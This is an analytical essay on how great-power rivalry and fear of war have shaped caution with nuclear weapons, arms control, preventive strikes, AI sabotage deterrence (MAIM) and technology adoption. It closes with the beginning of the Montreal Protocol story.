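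Crews had carried the cores of early bombs separately and inserted them in flight. In the late 1950s the military wanted weapons ready for immediate use, so designers sealed the cores inside, and one-point safety became essential. Rivalry had created this danger, but the laboratories took it seriously. Los Alamos even checked some designs with tiny secret experiments during the test moratorium of 1958–61. When American bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the ordinary explosives in several bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but none of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion.

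Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent people from arming a weapon without authorisation. In 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

Some commanders resisted the locks because a weapon that needs a code may be useless if an attack kills the people who know it or cuts the lines of communication. Partly for this reason, the navy kept the locks off its submarine missiles for decades. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the air force set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, though the air force has disputed this. The resistance fits the race models, since the commanders thought the locks reduced performance.

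The United States wanted Soviet officials to learn of the idea of putting coded locks on nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, discussed the locks in a public speech in Michigan. A lock on a Soviet missile would make it harder for a rogue officer to start a war, and it would not help the missile reach an American city. The United States could share the principle while keeping its circuits and codes secret. It is unclear how much the speech influenced Soviet practice, because Soviet leaders already had their own reasons to control their weapons tightly.

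One-point safety and the locks prevented accidents that would have hurt the United States and might have started a war, while leaving it with a powerful arsenal. Villagers beside the Techa River had no comparable influence over the Soviet programme that endangered them. Rivalry seems to harm safety least when the people in charge would themselves suffer from an accident and can prevent it without giving up much capability.

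### Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, drew a general warning from this history in a 2018 report, *Technology Roulette*. The University of Oxford's summary of his argument, also titled *Technology Roulette*, states that military superiority is "not synonymous with security". Danzig expects technologies that are complex, opaque, new and closely connected to produce accidents, sabotage and unintended effects. Each additional armed force that pursues superiority through them adds its own chance of a disaster, and some disasters will cross borders. He draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks, and applies the lesson to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. He wants the United States to plan for its own failures and to discuss the shared dangers with its rivals, but he does not ask it to stop competing.

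The Cold War accidents are better evidence that secrecy and haste lead to failures than that those failures harm everyone. Kyshtym and K-19 mainly hurt Soviet citizens. Bravo hurt people from other countries, but not the Soviet Union. An engineered pathogen or a self-spreading computer program could travel much further, so the warning applies more strongly to those technologies than to a reactor.

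Superiority has also brought benefits. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* points to the precision weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that the United States developed in the 1970s and 1980s, which helped its coalition win the 1991 ground war against Iraq in 100 hours. The article also counts the 2003 war as a success for these technologies. But in that war, American Patriot missile batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The weapons could be very effective and still fail in the way Danzig expects.

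*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that military spending on AI was then far too small to count as an arms race, but warns that governments which believe they are in one may cut corners on testing. The spending figures are now old, but the warning does not depend on them. In 1957, a mistaken belief about Soviet missiles was enough to make the US Air Force hurry.

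## When fear of war produces restraint

Fear of falling behind made the US Air Force hurry in 1957, but fear of war can also make governments hold back. Rivals who have frightened each other may agree to limit their weapons. A state that is able and willing to use force may instead threaten to attack a rival's programme, so that building the weapon becomes too dangerous. Unlike an agreement, such a threat can work even if the rival does not want a limit.

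### Nuclear agreements from 1958 to 1972

The first nuclear limit that the United States and the Soviet Union both observed was an informal halt to testing. In March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain hurried through their planned tests, and by early November all three countries had stopped. They signed no treaty and allowed no inspections. Fallout had alarmed the public since the Castle Bravo test, and the three governments were negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva.

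The moratorium lasted almost three years and ended as relations got worse. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. By the summer of 1961 the two sides were close to a military confrontation over Berlin. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September, and two months later the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the two countries conducted about 175 tests, more than in any other year. This fits the main claim, because a rising risk of war ended a precaution.

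The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the United States and the Soviet Union to work together to reduce the risk of nuclear war. During the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to negotiate through letters, one of which took about twelve hours to arrive. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles over Moscow radio because it was quicker. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, which at first used teleprinters. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Wider agreements followed in 1968 and 1972.

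| Agreement | What it restrained | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear test explosions | Producing and deploying weapons |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing, though it made misunderstandings less likely | All weapons |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | The arsenals of the five states that already had them |
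| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites in each country | Offensive weapons |
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | The number of launchers for long-range missiles | Bombers, and the number of warheads on each missile |

These agreements had large exceptions. The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing, and both the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after it than before. Underground tests were enough to develop warheads so small that one missile could carry several. The 1972 limits did not cover these extra warheads, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

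The agreements still achieved something. Fallout declined sharply after 1963. That year, Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The NPT is part of the reason, though American protection of allies such as Japan and West Germany probably mattered as much. The two superpowers could accept the treaty easily because it mainly restrained other countries.

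Fear of war was only one reason for these agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have usually served several purposes. Some supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted disarmament, some wanted a more stable nuclear balance, and others wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. A treaty that suits all three groups is more likely to pass, but it is weaker evidence that the governments had become cautious.

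### Whether the Cuban crisis caused the 1963 treaty

Khrushchev and Kennedy linked the crisis to a test ban in their letters. On 27 October 1962, at the most dangerous point of the crisis, Khrushchev wrote that a settlement over Cuba could make it easier to agree on banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied the next day that they should give priority to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban".

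But the idea of a partial ban was older than the crisis. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed one in September 1961. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis, the United States and Britain presented a draft treaty in Geneva that covered the same three environments as the final one. The Soviet Union rejected all three offers. The crisis may have changed its position.

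Agreement took another nine months because Kennedy and Khrushchev first tried to ban all tests. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten, and later came down to seven. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies, and the talks stalled. In July 1963 he accepted a partial ban, which needed no inspectors because other countries could detect atmospheric tests from a distance.

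By July 1963, Khrushchev had other reasons to agree to a test ban. The Soviet Union and China were quarrelling openly, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow that month for bitter talks. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have in 1961.

While Kennedy was seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union, he was also considering force against China. On 15 July he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

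The crisis probably hastened the treaty but was not enough to cause it. Without the crisis, it is harder to explain why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had refused three times before. But if fear alone had been enough, the two leaders should also have agreed on the complete ban they both said they wanted, and they did not.

Timing also matters, since fear seems to have encouraged restraint once the leaders no longer expected to need their weapons within weeks. Testing resumed in 1961 while the Berlin confrontation was still going on, whereas the test ban came after the danger over Cuba had passed. The hotline is a clearer case of cause and effect. American officials had suggested a direct link before October 1962, but the crisis showed how dangerous slow messages could be, and the two governments set up the link within a year.

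### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

The 1963 dispute over inspections illustrates a general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) note that states seldom agree to limit arms, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides and there should usually be a deal that leaves both better off. The standard explanation is that each side fears secret cheating. But a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it wanted, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom do this.

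Their answer is that inspectors learn too much. In their model, state A wants to prevent state B from arming. Under a deal, B does not arm and A makes concessions in return. B could still try to arm in secret. The model depends on five quantities:

- *λ*, the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period;
- *k*, what the attempt costs B;
- *G*, how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished it;
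- *τ*, the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- *S*, the total benefit of the deal to both states, and so the largest reward A can offer B for complying.

A success is obvious to everyone, so B loses its reward if it either succeeds or gets caught. Ignoring the small discount for later payoffs, A can make it worthwhile for B to comply when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

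The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

As an invented example, suppose that *λ* is 0.1, *k* is 0.2, *G* is 10 and *S* is 2. For a deal to hold, A then has to detect at least a third of B's unsuccessful attempts. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so that *G* is 20, A has to detect 89% of them. If spies and satellites would detect only 20%, a deal would require B to admit inspectors in either case.

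Inspection has an upper limit as well. The more A sees of B's bases and factories, the better it can plan an attack or build countermeasures, and at some point A would gain more by using this knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose B can safely allow only enough inspection for A to detect half of all unsuccessful attempts. A deal is then possible when *G* is 10 but not when it is 20. If inspectors learned nothing of military value, a workable deal would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat.

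Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods of arms competition that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. The great powers limited battleships in 1922 because spies and newspapers could count them. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, where checking compliance would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have shown France how weak British forces were, which one worried minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

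A 1964 American proposal to freeze the number of missiles failed, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a similar limit in 1972. By then, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos. Shorter-range missiles on trucks were harder to find, and in the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time. It later realised that it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a narrower method, in which a sensor at a production site could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

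Iraq shows what can happen when no such method exists. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was still hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

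In the model, a higher risk of war makes a deal more valuable, because there is more to gain from avoiding a war. But it also makes inspection more dangerous, because an enemy is more likely to use what it learns. The net effect depends largely on whether states can verify compliance from outside each other's territory. This helps explain why the fear left by the Cuban missile crisis led to a ban on atmospheric tests but not on underground ones.

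Disputes over inspection do not explain every failure, since Stalin would probably have kept building a bomb even if the Baruch Plan of 1946 had not required inspectors. Coe and Vaynman address a related objection, that some officials want superiority for its own sake, by pointing out that even those officials should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. That is true of a government that weighs costs, but officials whose job is to build weapons may not mind the expense.

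Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that states find it hardest to agree on limits to a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike and it has spread throughout the economy. An inspector would then need to see a great deal, much of it commercially or militarily sensitive. Advanced AI, unlike a ballistic missile, largely fits this description.

### Gray's paradox and the end of New START

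The strategist Colin Gray argued in his 1992 book *House of Cards* that hostility between states is a more basic obstacle to arms control than inspection. He thought that states that need limits are too hostile to agree on them, and that states able to agree hardly need them. If he is right, fear of war cannot produce much restraint through agreements. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) similarly argues that Russia and China now want to overturn the existing balance rather than stabilise it, so the United States cannot reach a meaningful deal with either.

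Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that states have signed arms control agreements in both good times and bad. They describe the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it before settling their dispute over a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, whose construction broke the ABM Treaty.

The 1963 test ban is a better counterexample than the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had almost gone to war the previous autumn and remained bitter rivals, yet the ban stopped both from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which they had done on a large scale only months before. By the time Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, he had been in power for more than two years and relations were improving.

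Gray's argument is more convincing about large reductions. The world's nuclear stockpile kept growing despite the agreements. It began to fall only as the rivalry wound down in the late 1980s, and is now about 12,000 warheads. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 supports his argument best. The United States and Russia, neither of which expected to fight the other, agreed to cut their deployed warheads by about two-thirds without any new inspections.

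Agreements made in calm periods can survive later crises. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and, for a time, its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency arrangements a year after the invasion. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

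Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time. According to the Russian account in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington instead wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that by late September no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in force. A Kremlin spokesman complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun.

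Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no negotiations on limits. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. A week earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals.

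The end of New START counts against a simple version of the competing claim that fear of war produces restraint. The war in Ukraine has raised the risk of fighting between Russia and NATO, yet the two largest nuclear powers now have fewer limits on their arsenals than before the war. This may be because leaders in 2026 have not had a scare like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but that would mean restraint depends on first narrowly avoiding a catastrophe.

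### Preventive strikes

A state that cannot get an agreement may try force. If its threats work, the result is deterrence, not strictly restraint, but it could still slow a dangerous technology.

States have often been willing to carry out such threats. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Good Authority's list includes Allied raids on German sites in the Second World War, attacks on Iranian sites during the Iran–Iraq War, and Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

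Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also looked for cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear program but did not. A study of attacks alone could not show what held other states back. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation reliably deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor, a result other researchers reproduced in 2020 using the original data and code.

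This makes threats credible between enemies, but it does not show that the targets give way. In a few cases they may have. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, though sanctions and years of secret talks also played a part. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear weapon in late 2003, mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure. China, however, continued its programme while American officials were considering an attack, and it tested a bomb in October 1964.

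Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, is the best-known test of what happens when a state uses force. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June, before it began operating. Iraq was already interested in a bomb, but its effort was small and poorly organised. Making plutonium secretly at Osirak would also have been difficult, because French engineers would have worked there and international inspectors would have visited.

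After the attack, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead a secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme's staff grew from a few hundred to several thousand during the 1980s. One of its main methods was to separate uranium isotopes with large magnets, as the United States had done in the Second World War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi records and interviewed former scientists, concludes that the strike turned a drifting effort into a determined one.

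Foreign governments discovered the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War. By then, Coe and Vaynman write, Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons. Defenders of the Israeli attack rightly point out that it closed off the plutonium route and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, but it took a much larger war to end the secret programme. Israel had a better outcome in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor in 2007. No evidence has emerged that Syria built another.

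### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium enrichment plants Iran was known to operate. The strikes therefore greatly reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium openly.

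They also ended most outside monitoring of Iran's nuclear activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law on 2 July. In September it agreed with the agency on procedures for new inspections, but cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

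Before the strikes, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and that the IAEA and Western governments believe much of it survived. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this material, but inspectors could not go in.

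A fourth enrichment plant may also exist at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections would conflict with its "essential security considerations" while it remained under threat. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after indirect US-Iranian talks in Geneva. In September, four Western governments said in a joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), that no technical or safety reason prevented inspectors from returning. That does not answer Iran's objection that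 inspectors might help the next attack. As of November, the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

The strikes are only one reason for this loss of information. Iran had restricted inspections since February 2021, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was breaking its obligations. Iran also has a reason to conceal the remaining uranium, because uncertainty about it is useful in negotiations. But inspectors could still measure most of the uranium enriched to 60% before the attacks, and now the agency cannot say where it is or whether Iran has stopped enriching.

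### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the logic of preventive attack to AI. They expect that the first state to build superintelligence would either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that either outcome would endanger every other state. A rival that saw such a project nearing success would therefore have a strong reason to disable it.

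If every government knows that rivals would sabotage an attempt at AI dominance, none should expect one to succeed, so none should try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. A rival could begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a project's training data or disable its chips. It could then move to open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally to physical attacks on data centres.

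The threat of sabotage might produce restraint because, in the race models, a state accepts less risk of disaster when haste does little to improve its chance of winning. Reliable sabotage would remove most of the benefit of haste, because finishing early would no longer bring victory. But the threat would not necessarily favor careful projects. A rival that fears domination has reason to attack a careful project as well as a reckless one, and it has more time to do so if careful work takes longer.

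The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold and other critics doubt that a rival could see enough to tell which AI projects are dangerous. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what is being trained there. A better algorithm might also produce a sudden advance without any new buildings. A government could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja argue that states do not need a perfect view of rivals' AI projects. The largest projects need enormous amounts of computing power, which is hard to hide, and AI companies employ many people whose phones and messages foreign spies can target. This is plausible while companies remain fairly open. But a company that expects sabotage has a strong reason to improve its security, and Iraq and Iran became harder to observe after attacks. Stronger security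 would also help keep dangerous models away from terrorists, another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, but it is difficult to keep out terrorists and thieves while leaving enough access to reassure a rival government.

Another difficulty is deciding when a rival's AI progress calls for action. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI systems improve gradually. A state that waits for proof may act too late, while one that acts early may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial product. Hendrycks and his co-authors focus on the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with little human help, because each improvement could then speed up the next. They reply that nuclear deterrence also works without perfectly clear limits, and that governments can clarify their own by discussing them.

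The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is only partly convincing. A nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it knows what has happened. Under MAIM, a state must act on a forecast, before the danger appears. MAIM therefore resembles Israel's threat against Iraq more than the one that kept the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting.

A preventive strike between the United States and China could escalate because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons, unlike the targets of most past preventive strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that a state start with quiet sabotage and use bombs only as a last resort. They also recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond and build large data centres away from cities. These measures would make accidental escalation less likely, but they would not help much if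 one side believed it was about to lose permanently. That side might consider a limited attack too weak, especially if its rival had copied the AI system to other sites.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the American lead in AI to the atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and thinks China could decide to act before it falls too far behind. He expects the obvious move to be against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenging the United States to resist. Ferguson would prefer an agreement on AI arms control before there is a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis.

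## Whether the post-1945 order has supported caution

Fear of war has sometimes produced restraint, but usually after a narrow escape. The post-1945 order might offer a safer route if it keeps the great powers calm enough to be careful without a scare. That argument has four premises:

1. The order lowered rivalry among the great powers, and not only the risk of war.
2. Lower rivalry slowed the push for new capabilities or made states more careful with them.
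3. Institutions and open science gave people who worried about a technology a way to limit it.
4. Complacency and the faster spread of technology did not cancel these gains.

How well the premises hold has changed over time. The Cold War began to wind down in 1989, and the return of open rivalry is conveniently dated to Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014.

| Premise | Cold War | 1989 to about 2014 | Since about 2014 |
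|---|---|---|---|
| The order lowered rivalry | Among American allies, but not between the blocs | Largely true, though the Soviet collapse did much of the work | Less and less true |
| Lower rivalry slowed the push for new capabilities | Hard to test, because the main rivalry stayed intense | True of nuclear and chemical weapons | Weapons limits lapse as rivalry returns |
| Institutions and science gave caution a channel | Sometimes, as with fallout and the ozone layer | True of several weapons, less so of biology | Still true where limits are cheap |
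| Complacency and diffusion did not cancel the gains | Complacency was rarely the problem | Doubtful for new technologies | Governments are trying to catch up |

### Rivalry and arsenals since 1945

During the Cold War, the post-1945 order reduced rivalry mainly inside the American alliance system. Before 1945, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan had each armed against at least one of the others. Afterwards they stopped, and West Germany and Japan relied on American protection instead of building nuclear weapons. But NATO was one side of the contest with the Soviet Union, so the order did more to organise that rivalry than to reduce it.

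The order did not prevent the nuclear build-up, which peaked in 1986 at more than 64,000 warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, estimate that states had built some 125,000 warheads by 2013, about 97% of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. This concentration fits the idea that rivalry drives the push for new capabilities, but it also means that the order failed to reduce the rivalry that mattered most.

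Rivalry with Moscow only partly explains the nuclear arsenal the United States built. The country produced roughly 66,500 weapons of about 100 types, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013). Norris blames competition between the army, navy and air force, a belief that superiority would bring security, and a "hyperactive definition of deterrence". The armed services would have competed for money under any foreign policy, though without a Soviet threat Congress would probably have given them much less.

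The evidence for the argument is much better after 1989. Official figures in *Number of Nuclear Warheads* show that the American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 5,113 in 2009, a cut of 77%. The inspected ban on chemical weapons dates from 1993, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground explosions, dates from 1996. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996.

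Countries gave up less under these limits than it might seem. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and could use the results in computer simulations, while most armies had little use for their ageing chemical weapons. Even so, the American Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, and the treaty has never taken effect. India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, which the two superpowers had kept for thirty years, so it could build defences against smaller states such as North Korea. Fear of an arms race had given Washington a reason to stay in the treaty during the Cold War, but that fear had faded by 2002.

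It is also unclear how much of the calm the order produced. The Soviet collapse removed one of the two main rivals, and international institutions did not cause it. The order may have helped by giving Russia and China institutions to join. But rivalry has returned since 2014, even though the United Nations still meets and China and the United States still trade on a large scale. China had about 250 nuclear warheads in 2013 and about 600 by 2025. Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023, and the last treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear arsenals has expired.

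### Two centuries of technology adoption

Three periods are too few to show that lower rivalry slows technology. Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at The Economist, used a far longer record in *Technological Change and the International System*. They studied how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted 20 technologies between 1820 and 2008, from railways and telephones to computers and cash machines.

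In Milner and Solstad's theory, new technology hurts established businesses, which press the government to block it. A government that feels safe can give in to this pressure, but one that fears attack or coercion cannot risk falling behind. Milner and Solstad expect such fears to be greater when power is spread among many states, because more states can then challenge one another.

To measure how concentrated power is, they took each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. They combined the shares into an index:

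concentration = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Here *s* is a state's share and *n* is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. If one of five states has 60% of the world's resources and the others have 10% each, the index is 0.5. Its actual value has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 since the early nineteenth century.

Milner and Solstad then looked at the yearly growth in each technology per person, such as kilometres of railway or number of telephones. They dropped a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that abandoning the telegram did not count as backwardness. They controlled for wars, civil wars, the form of government and how widely other countries, especially nearby ones, used the technology. When concentration falls by one standard deviation, from its average of 0.28 to 0.24, adoption speeds up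 by almost a third, from 4.26% to 5.6% a year.

This estimate draws on more than 82,000 observations, but that number overstates the evidence because concentration has the same value for every country in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values. When Milner and Solstad average adoption across the world for each year, the link remains, and concentration alone accounts for about 40% of the variation. Changes in concentration also help predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

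The result holds for major and minor powers, inside and outside Europe, and for the twentieth century alone. It also holds when the index excludes each country's own resources, so it cannot come from a country's rapid growth changing the index. As the theory predicts, the effect is larger, by about 20%, when the analysis excludes televisions and cash machines, which add little to a country's strength.

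Two other checks, in Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix*, are less reassuring. In one, they replace concentration with the number of coalitions the great powers could form, and the worldwide link disappears once they allow for the spread of democracy. In the other, they allow for the previous year's adoption rate, and the worldwide estimate falls from about seven times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) to about twice. The link is probably real, but it is less certain than one would expect from the number of observations.

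Sweden's railways show how the theory might work. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament refused to pay for railways. Landowners feared the political effects of industrialisation, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, ending decades of peace among the great powers. Although the fighting was more than a thousand miles away, parliament soon approved large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on building railways.

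This evidence supports only part of the claim that lower rivalry makes states more careful, because a country can adopt a technology quickly without being careless. Doubling the number of telephones in a few years, for example, endangers nobody. Most of the 20 technologies are civilian, and a country that adopts one late can buy a version whose faults others have already found. Milner and Solstad include "prohibitive safety standards" among the barriers that governments use to keep technology out. The health objection in Sweden was a bad one, but Milner and Solstad did not measure safety rules or accidents, so they cannot say whether competition generally removes useful precautions or only protection for old industries.

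They also found no link between concentration and the invention of the 20 technologies. For a weapon that nobody has built yet, invention matters more than adoption. During the Cold War, power was highly concentrated and adoption was about 1.8 percentage points a year slower than their other variables would predict, yet the two strongest states were racing to build nuclear weapons. Their concentration index seems to capture how threatened most countries feel rather than how much the two strongest fear each other.

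Concentration of power may even help restraint while the leading states remain rivals. Milner and Solstad point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which would have been harder with more great powers to satisfy.

### Taylor's "creative insecurity"

The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), studies countries that invent technologies as well as those that adopt them. He argues that a country's rate of innovation depends on the balance between foreign threats and domestic tensions. Like Milner and Solstad, he expects people who lose from new technology to use politics to slow it. When foreign threats outweigh domestic tensions, a condition he calls "creative insecurity", leaders have a reason to overrule these opponents, because innovation can help the country make its own weapons or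 earn the money to import what it needs.

In slides for a talk titled *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2018) shows that countries under greater external threat tended to innovate faster between 1975 and 1995. Taiwan, Israel and South Korea, which all had dangerous neighbours, were among those that gained ground fastest in patents. He also scored more than 30 countries on whether their main threats were external or internal, and those with mainly external threats generally did better.

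The scores are open to question, however, because Taylor counts strikes, inequality and recent civil war as signs of domestic tension, and any of these might slow innovation in a country with no foreign enemies. Canada and Switzerland, which faced little direct danger from their neighbours, were among the most innovative countries in the same slides. Taylor concludes only that international relationships "may indeed matter". Drezner (2019) notes in *Technological change and international relations* that new technology also changes relations between states.

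If Taylor is right, people should invent somewhat less in a calmer world, which would support the idea that the order slowed the push for new capabilities. But Taylor and Jon Schmid also found that American security alliances had a positive effect on innovation, according to Georgia Tech. Taylor's account of how expertise spreads suggests that this is because allies can easily send students to one another's universities, invest in one another's factories and hire one another's engineers. The order may therefore have encouraged invention through alliances while also reducing it by making the world calmer.

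Taylor's theory also treats opposition to new technology mainly as a defence of jobs, wealth or power, but some opponents are right about the danger. A threatened government that has learned to overrule people protecting their own interests may find it just as easy to overrule people whose warnings are correct.

### The Montreal Protocol

Institutions and open science had one of their clearest successes with a civilian technology, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United Nations Environment Programme adopted a plan for international research in 1977, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. In 1985 British scientists reported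 a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later, during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union ratified it in 1988.

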